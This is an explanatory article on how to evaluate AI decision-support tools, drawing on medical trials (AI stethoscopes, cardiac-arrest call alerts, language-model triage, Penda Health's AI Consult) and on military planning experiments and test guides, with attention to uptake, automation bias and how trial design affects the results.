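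In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports 1,342 new heart failure cases in the stethoscope group and 1,984 in the other. That is 1.9 and 2.3 cases per 1,000 registered patients, a wider gap than the ratio of 0.94 implies, presumably because the published analysis adjusts for differences between practices.

This comparison is an intention-to-treat analysis. It counts every patient in the group to which their practice was randomly assigned, even if no doctor there ever switched the device on. It therefore measures the effect of supplying the stethoscopes, which is what a health service needs to know because it can buy them for practices but cannot make doctors use them. It also preserves the benefit of randomisation, because the two groups differ only by chance and in what the researchers gave them.

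The 972 doctors and other staff who used the stethoscope made 12,725 examinations with it, about 13 each, or roughly one a month. Use declined during the year, and after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. The researchers told Digital Health, for its report *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026), that the stethoscope added steps to routine care and did not connect well with patients' electronic records.

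Using the stethoscope involved more work than making the 15-second recording. According to the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), each clinician had to install an app on their own phone, log in and pair the phone with every stethoscope in the practice. A positive result then led to a blood test and perhaps a referral. About two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it.

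### Why examined patients had more diagnoses

News outlets first reported the trial as a success in August 2025, after a conference presentation. They said that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the trial had already finished by then, and only the analysis differed.

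The conference figures came from a per-protocol analysis, which compares people according to the treatment they actually received. The researchers matched patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients at the other practices who had attended at least one face-to-face consultation. They could link the necessary records for only about half the examined patients.

| Condition | Diagnosis rate in examined patients relative to matched patients (95% confidence interval) |
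|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

Practices were randomly assigned to receive the stethoscopes, but doctors chose which patients to examine with them. Doctors are more likely to use a stethoscope on a breathless patient than on one with a sore knee, and breathless patients are more likely to have heart failure whatever device the doctor uses.

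This kind of selection could produce a ratio above 2 even if the device were useless. For example, 5% of breathless patients and 0.5% of all others might receive a heart failure diagnosis within a year. If 40% of the examined patients and 10% of the comparison patients were breathless, 2.3% of the examined group and 0.95% of the comparison group would receive the diagnosis, a ratio of 2.4.

Matching removes some of this bias. Researchers can match patients on recorded details such as age or blood pressure, but the records may not show how worried the doctor was. The atrial fibrillation result is perhaps the easiest to believe, because an ECG shows the heart's rhythm directly and many people with the condition have no symptoms. But a doctor who had just felt an irregular pulse would still have had a good reason to use the device.

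Eko Health's announcement of the trial includes the claim that AI can "improve population-level outcomes", but the population-level comparison showed no benefit. The researchers were more careful, putting the intention-to-treat result first in the paper and describing the higher detection as an association with use.

They also said that the algorithms had performed well, which is less certain. A reader commented on StatsChat that the stethoscope's sensitivity in the trial was only 20% to 40%, with specificity above 90%, and that it was unclear how the researchers established who had each condition. If they counted every type of heart failure, low sensitivity would be unsurprising, since the algorithm is designed to detect only weak pumping.

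### How low use dilutes an effect

Consider a practice that diagnoses 20 patients with heart failure a year without the device, and assume that the device doubles detection among the patients examined with it. If doctors examine patients who would have accounted for 16 of the 20 diagnoses, the total rises to 36. If they examine patients who would have accounted for only two, it rises to 22, an increase of 10%. In general,

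practice-wide ratio = 1 + *u* × (*r* − 1)

where *r* is the ratio among examined patients and *u* is the share of diagnoses that those patients would have accounted for anyway. In the second case *u* is 0.1 and *r* is 2, which gives 1.1. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, TRICORDER would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a rise of that size, despite its 1.5 million patients.

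The choice of outcome dilutes the effect further. Only about half of people with heart failure have weak pumping, but the trial counted all types because medical records rarely distinguish them. If one of the two diagnoses in the example were a type the device cannot detect, the practice-wide rise would be 5%.

Kelshiker and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect to low use. Low use did limit what the device could achieve, but it does not easily explain both of the trial's results. The examined patients made up at most 1.8% of those registered. If their risk of heart failure had been average, *u* would be 1.8%, and a true ratio of 2.33 would raise diagnoses across the practices by only 2.4%, too small a rise to notice. But doctors were supposed to choose patients with symptoms. If those patients had five times the average risk, *u* would be 9% and the expected rise 12%, far above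 the confidence interval's upper limit of 2%. Even if half of the extra diagnoses came too late to count, the expected rise would be 6%.

The fivefold risk is a guess, but some increase in risk is very likely, so the figure of 2.33 probably overstates the device's effect. A much smaller benefit, near the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval, would fit both results.

A related algorithm did lead to more diagnoses when doctors could use it with ordinary ECGs. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a randomised trial with 120 US primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Teams with the software diagnosed weak pumping in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for teams without it. The software may have succeeded partly because doctors did not have to adopt a new device.

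### Software that listens to emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then explain how to give chest compressions. They miss about a quarter of cases. The Danish company Corti developed software that transcribes the call and predicts whether the patient is in cardiac arrest.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls that Copenhagen's emergency service received in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. Its median time to recognise an arrest was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It caught 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and missed only 10 that they had caught. However, only 21% of the calls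 it flagged were cardiac arrests, and the rest were false alarms.

These results might suggest that the software would help dispatchers recognise another 117 arrests, or 127 in every 1,000. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which the same research group tested this. The software analysed live calls, and whenever it flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a computer randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main analysis covered the 654 flagged calls that were genuine arrests and met the trial's other conditions.

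| Result | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the alerts could have lowered recognition by as much as 2 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after the software detected it, whether or not they could see its alert.

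On live calls, the software's sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, almost exactly the same as on the recordings in 2019. The retrospective test therefore predicted the software's accuracy very well, but it predicted the dispatchers' performance poorly.

Testing on recordings could not show how dispatchers would respond to alerts. In the trial, more than four out of five alerts were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers could check an alert by asking whether the patient was conscious and breathing, but this was probably hardest in the calls where they most needed help. In the 2014 recordings, the caller was beside the patient in 83% of the arrests that dispatchers recognised and 67% of those that only the software caught.

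Ignoring an alert was sometimes reasonable. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised another 54 arrests and sent a full cardiac-arrest response to another 1,519 calls that did not need one, or 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised. This would have increased ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. A service might accept that increase to save lives, but only if it had crews to spare.

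Tests on recordings also could not show that the servers were too small for the live workload, which caused the software to miss a quarter of all calls during the trial. In the 2019 study, the software produced a result only at the end of each recording, when an alert would have been least useful. For the trial, it updated its estimate every second.

The trial may have underestimated the software's benefit because the same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts. They may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising cardiac arrests unaided.

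### What to measure before launch

Even an excellent accuracy test can leave out uptake, the time the tool takes, the share of alerts that people act on, and the room for improvement over current practice. A buyer can estimate all four before paying for a large trial or a national launch.

To measure uptake, a pilot study of the stethoscope should count breathless patients and record how many of them the doctors examined with it. The number of examinations means little unless testers also know how many patients should have had one. Testers should also look at each practice separately. The TRICORDER protocol treated an average of fewer than five recordings a month per practice as a warning sign. The average over the year was about 11, which would not have triggered the warning, but it would also have been 11 if 29 practices had made 30 recordings a month and the other 67 only three. The pilot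 also has to last for months so that the novelty wears off.

Testers should time the whole task, from unlocking the phone to entering the result in the patient's record, in real appointments with ordinary doctors. They should also include the time spent following up false alarms. Even a two-minute examination would take up a fifth of a ten-minute appointment.

The share of alerts acted on can mislead, as the agreement rate does, because people would often have done what an alert recommends without it. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert, but they also recognised 90.5% of those for which the alert was hidden. A better measure is the share of otherwise missed cases that people catch because of the alert. Without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests. They missed 22, so the alerts helped them catch perhaps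 8 of the 30, or 27%. Pilots who ignore collision advisories reduce the benefit of an accurate system in the same way.

Room for improvement is the easiest of these to check and perhaps the most neglected. The Danish researchers planned their trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so recognising every one would have added only 9.5 points. The 2019 data had suggested that the room for improvement was small, since dispatchers had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the software caught.

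TRICORDER's plan was also optimistic. It aimed to detect a rise from about 17 heart failure diagnoses per practice to 22, assuming that each practice would examine at least 60 patients a year. At that minimum, practices would need one extra diagnosis for every 12 patients examined. Only one in ten patients in the 2022 accuracy test had weak pumping, even though doctors had already referred every patient in that test for a scan. Practices averaged about 133 examinations, which made the target less demanding but still difficult.

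A tool may help more where current care misses more cases. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a Nigerian trial in which an AI stethoscope doubled detection of a pregnancy-related heart condition compared with routine obstetric care. Heart scans are scarce in such settings, so doctors have fewer other ways to detect the condition.

Multiplying these measures together gives a rough forecast. For every 1,000 cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, the trial's figures give:

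| Step | Arrests remaining |
|---|---|
| The software is running | 747 |
| It flags the arrest | 635 |
| The dispatcher would have missed the arrest without an alert | 60 |
| The dispatcher recognises the arrest because of the alert | About 17 |

The last figure could be anywhere from zero to about 43, and even 43 is far below the 127 that the retrospective study suggested. A silent trial could have provided the first three figures before any dispatcher saw an alert. Estimating the last figure requires showing dispatchers the alerts, for example in simulated calls with as many false alarms as they would face at work.

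## Language models giving medical advice: benchmarks, simulated users and real users

The Copenhagen software had two possible outputs, an alert or no alert. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, accepts any text and replies with text. In an Oxford experiment in 2024, three large language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of medical scenarios, but members of the public who used the same models named one in about a third of them.

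### Why free text is harder to test

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so testers have to ask each question repeatedly, whereas screening software normally gives the same mammogram the same score every time. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test that sent one set of symptoms, including a constant headache and blurred vision, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers chose these cheap, fast models because symptom-checking apps are most likely to use them, and ran each demographic version of the patient 30 times per model. Thirty repeats will reveal an answer that changes often, but by the 3/n rule, a dangerous answer that never appears in them could still occur up to about 10% of the time.

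*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation would change were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) if family or friends had played down the symptoms, and the change was usually towards less urgent care. The researchers collected one response per version, so they could estimate the average effect of such details but not how often the same patient would get different advice by asking twice.

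The result also depends on how testers ask the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the ChatGPT Health test, argues that the format caused part of the measured failure. For example, a model that must choose an urgency level immediately cannot first ask how long the pain has lasted.

### The Oxford experiment

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

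Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. A computer randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the others did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which people got right 43% of the time. The models alone averaged 56% on that question, so even perfect communication between users and models would have left many people with the wrong advice about where to seek care.

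The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written case. Someone with real chest pain would have more reason to read the reply carefully and could answer questions that the scenario did not cover, but might also be frightened.

### Where the information was lost

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
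| Model mentioned one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on a minor detail. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one reply recommended lying down in a dark room and the other recommended emergency care.

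The second loss was larger. The model mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them relevant. People then named an average of 1.33 conditions, 39% of them relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

The scoring may have made the gap look slightly bigger than it was. An answer needed only one relevant condition to score, so a model that listed more conditions than a person did would have had more chances to score.

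Doctors take a history to get relevant information that patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap" and cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. The paper proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice, and scores models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude this way.

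*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with clinicians in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than human experts for diagnostic rigour but still scored lower for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). Neither work repeats the Oxford experiment with members of the public. The Oxford figures describe models from 2024 and may be too low, or otherwise wrong, for current ones.

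### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Developers often cite scores on medical exams. Bean and colleagues tested each model on 236 questions about the relevant conditions, drawn from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

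A simulated user should be a better predictor because it involves a conversation. The researchers had a second language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The simulation reproduced a little over half of the fall in accuracy seen with real users for naming conditions, and none of the fall for choosing the right course of action.

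Simulated patients were even less useful for finding the scenarios in which people would struggle. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients did 30 percentage points better in one scenario than in another at choosing a course of action, real people did about 10 points better. For naming conditions, simulated and real results showed no relationship with any of the three models. Each comparison used only ten scenarios, which could hide a weak relationship but not one close enough for simulated patients to replace human testers.

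Simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. They probably reported symptoms more completely than people do and copied the model's answer more faithfully.

Simulation still makes sense as an early screen, because a tool that gives dangerous advice to a cooperative simulated patient is unlikely to be safe with a real one. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used simulation this way in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, testing a tool made by their employer, Verily, before any prospective use with patients. Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, argues that the next step should be testing with diverse, real users, similar to clinical trials for new medicines (University of Oxford,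 2026).

### Penda Health: fewer errors in the notes

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the users are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's first language-model tool gave feedback when they clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or prescription. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up marks a serious one that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

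*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. (The abstract gives a total of 39,849, slightly more than the sum of these figures.) Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen.

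A panel of 108 doctors then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
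| Tests ordered | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are relative reductions. For treatment, they imply that the doctors found errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. An error rate that high suggests either poor care or strict marking.

The doctors also disagreed with one another a great deal. Korom and colleagues found kappa values of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the doctors did not know which group they were rating, random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

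More seriously, the reviewing doctors judged notes rather than patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 20% longer. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be better recording of the same care. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had adapted to having a language model assess their notes. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

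### What the rollout support added

In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

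The table shows larger reductions in three of the four types of error after the coaching began, but the confidence intervals overlap. In the first month, Penda had also fixed a fault that tests before launch had not revealed. Warnings had arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once. The study cannot separate the effect of faster warnings from that of the coaching.

Patients were about as likely to feel better with either group of clinicians. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their reports may also not reflect the quality of care well, because patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to go elsewhere for help (7.9% against 12.3%), possibly because they got the medicine they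 wanted.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The decision-support tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing who had used the tool.

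Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread so unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it.

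The trial was far too small to contradict the earlier study. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures. If failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, there would have been 2.6 fewer per 1,000 patients. That is well inside the trial's range of 13 fewer to 1 more, and by a rough calculation, detecting it would take about 130,000 patients.

Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI Consult, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. But prescribing changed less. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the share of correct antibiotic decisions did not differ significantly.

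The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified 72% of the time, so clinicians could have made much better use of the tool. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no incentives to use it.

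Earlier experience with the tool may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from it. Among those who could see the warnings, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

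A two-week follow-up is also too short to detect some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician said AI Consult had helped her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Treating the defect may greatly benefit the child ten years later without changing a 14-day outcome.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers in Pakistan measured over-reliance directly by planting errors in a language model's advice. Their first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in the summer of 2025 with GPT-4o and 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The planted errors lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by 14 points.

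*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of a possible remedy for automation bias. Seventy-two physicians who had trained in AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. About half the physicians also saw two nudges. The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, shown to set their expectations. The second was a coloured light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three different language models' verdicts. Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

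The average alone does not show whether physicians rejected more bad advice or made better use of good advice. The light may also work less well outside the trial. Other models can probably spot an error that researchers inserted into a correct answer. But when a case is hard enough that ChatGPT gets it wrong, the other models may too, and the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A better test of the light would use ChatGPT's own errors.

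Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in an experiment, wrong but fluent explanations lowered non-physicians' accuracy by up to about 21%, while experienced physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than the experienced physicians did. These results may differ from those for the Pakistani physicians because the Pakistani physicians faced harder cases or subtler errors.

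Results also depend on how the tool fits into the doctor's work. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs and criticise both. The clinicians scored 82% when they answered first, 85% when the model answered first, and 75% with ordinary resources. An earlier trial with the same cases and the standard GPT-4 interface found no significant benefit, although the model alone scored about the same in both trials.

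Among clinicians who answered first, decisions improved in 36% of cases after they saw the analysis and got worse in 8%. The model's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A tester who plants errors only in the model's advice would miss the errors that a doctor's mistake can cause the model to make.

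### What to retest after an update

Developers often replace language models within months, and a clinic can change its instructions to the model or switch to another one. AI Consult can run on any general-purpose model. Agweyu and colleagues therefore regard their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a "locked" configuration, so their results apply only as long as that configuration doesn't change.

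A model that scores higher on a benchmark does not necessarily make a better tool. OpenAI reports that o3 scored twice as high as the earlier GPT-4o on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. But Penda had preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer, because clinicians ignore warnings that arrive after they have moved on.

| What to retest | Method | What an update might change |
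|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Rerun stored cases several times each | New errors in cases that the old version handled well |
| Consistency | Reword the same cases | Advice that depends on irrelevant details |
| Warning levels | Run the new version silently on live visits | Many more or fewer red warnings |
| Speed | Run at the busiest expected load | Warnings that come too late |
| Error detection | Give clinicians planted and natural errors | Mistakes that are rarer or more convincing |
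| Communication | Have real patients or volunteers use it | Questions they cannot answer, or replies they misread |

An updated tool can make fewer errors overall but still fail on cases the old version got right. Suppose the old version gives bad advice in 40 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one in 25, but 15 of those 25 are new errors. Clinicians who have learned the old tool's weak spots will not be looking for these errors, so testers should count both new and corrected errors, not only the total.

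The first four tests need few people and could be repeated after every update. The last two are expensive, so a clinic could reasonably reserve them for when the earlier tests show a change above a preset limit, or when the screen or workflow changes. It should also repeat them at fixed intervals, because small updates can together change the tool substantially.

### When the tool prepares or carries out orders

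A clinician can ignore AI Consult and keep the original plan. That protection is weaker when the software fills in a prescription for the clinician to sign, and disappears when it sends the prescription by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes five levels: information, advice, actions that a person confirms, limited actions that the software takes without case-by-case approval, and long-term management that adapts by itself. The paper assigns a level to each task in its workflow, so the same model might only advise on diagnoses but book follow-up appointments by itself.

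When a tool prepares orders, testers have to check the order as well as the text that explains it, because the explanation might recommend 5 milligrams while the order form contains 50. Testers should plant errors, including wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders for the wrong patient, and measure how many clinicians sign them. Liu and Liu require approval to be informed and specific to the case, so a quick click on "accept all" does not qualify.

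If the software acts without approval, clinicians can't catch its errors beforehand, so its own error rate has to be low enough for safety. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers found 4% of red-warning advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians could reject that advice, but software that carried out all its own advice would have acted on it. By the 3/n rule, proving that the rate of rare errors is low enough takes a very large number of test orders.

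Testers also have to try to make the software exceed its permissions, for example by asking it to prescribe a drug outside its approved list. They should cut off its laboratory data to check that it stops, and measure how quickly staff can find and cancel orders it has already sent. Liu and Liu propose a written safety case that ties each permission to evidence from where the tool will be used, with rules for withdrawing the permission when conditions change. Their examples show how to classify tools but don't establish that any tool is safe at a given level, and they consider it acceptable for a tool never to go beyond giving advice.

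## Military decision support: test guides and experiments

Some military decision-support tools combine data from many sensors to detect possible threats, according to the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023). Others propose courses of action, which are alternative plans for a mission. For an airstrike, each plan might send a bomber from a different direction with different supporting aircraft. COA-GPT, an experimental US Army tool, is meant to cut this planning from hours or days to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

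Military planners rarely have anything as clear as a biopsy, which radiologists can use to check a tool's verdict. A commander carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. Opponents adapt, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* also warns against relying too heavily on whatever can be counted. It cites the "body count" of Robert McNamara, US defence secretary during the Vietnam War, which was easy to measure but did not show who was winning.

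A tool's benefit is hard to measure even in combat. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, believes the tool has saved many aircraft. His testimony deserves some weight, but the number saved depends on how many would have been lost without the tool, which nobody observed.

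### Developmental and operational testing

The US military divides testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications and the terms of its contract, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions, and testers check whether it helps those users do their job. The distinction matters because a system can meet a flawed specification, as TCAS II did in the Washington collision.

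The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. The guidebook's first edition leaves much of the discussion of generative AI, the technology behind COA-GPT, to later editions.

The guidebook starts from the premise that exhaustive testing is impossible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, engineers often cannot see why, and developers keep altering the system during testing. Even a simple planning problem has too many versions to test. If ten conditions, such as cloud cover and fuel, can each take five values, there are almost ten million combinations.

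For this reason, the guidebook recommends involving testers while others are still writing the requirements. A requirement should be testable in principle, and someone must also be able to design a workable test programme for it. "The tool must never propose an unsafe plan" fails the second condition, because by the 3/*n* rule no feasible number of trials could establish "never".

### One requirement, two kinds of test

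The table shows how testers could apply the two kinds of testing to a hypothetical tool that recommends which aircraft and weapons should strike a target. The tool is required to "help planners produce sound plans quickly". The procedures and pass marks are illustrations and do not come from the guidebook.

| Kind of test | Procedure | Measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Run 1,000 stored problems and check each plan against limits on range, fuel and weapons | Share of plans within all limits | 98% |
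| Developmental | Change one detail at a time, such as cloud cover | Share of plans that change when they should and only then | 95% |
| Operational | Give ordinary crews comparable problems with and without the tool, in random order | Time to an approved plan, and share of approved plans that outside experts consider sound | Half the time, with the share of sound plans no more than 2 percentage points lower |
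| Operational | Plant errors, such as a sensor that cannot see through the forecast cloud | Share of flawed plans that crews approve | At most 5% |

A tool could pass both developmental tests but fail the third test because crews distrust it and redo each plan by hand. It could also pass the third test but fail the fourth if its own errors were too rare to affect the third test's average result.

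The guidebook also calls for testers to examine human-systems integration (how well a system fits the people who use it), calibrated trust, and human-machine teaming. Each of these still needs a measure suited to the particular tool. The guidebook draws on test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

Testers often measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. For the strike-planning tool, testers could also give crews a second task, such as answering radio calls, and count the calls they miss. A tool that saves typing but requires constant checking might reduce the physical demand crews report while causing them to miss more calls.

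Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's reliability. If 95% of the tool's plans are sound in clear weather and 70% in storms, planners with calibrated trust should accept fewer of its plans in storms. Testers need separate results for each condition, because planners who accept 90% of plans in both may look sensible on average.

The natural way to test teamwork is to compare planners alone, the tool alone, and planners with the tool, as in the insulin example. The US Air Force's public experiments show what happens when the results omit one of the three.

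### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military software team wrote planning tools on site. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during operations, worked on simulated combat problems. Each experiment covered a different part of their job.

| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
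|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted against an object, such as attack or rescue | Decisions seven times as fast with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors on a par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July | Choose the weapon system for each target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people |
| DASH 3, September | Propose complete courses of action | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

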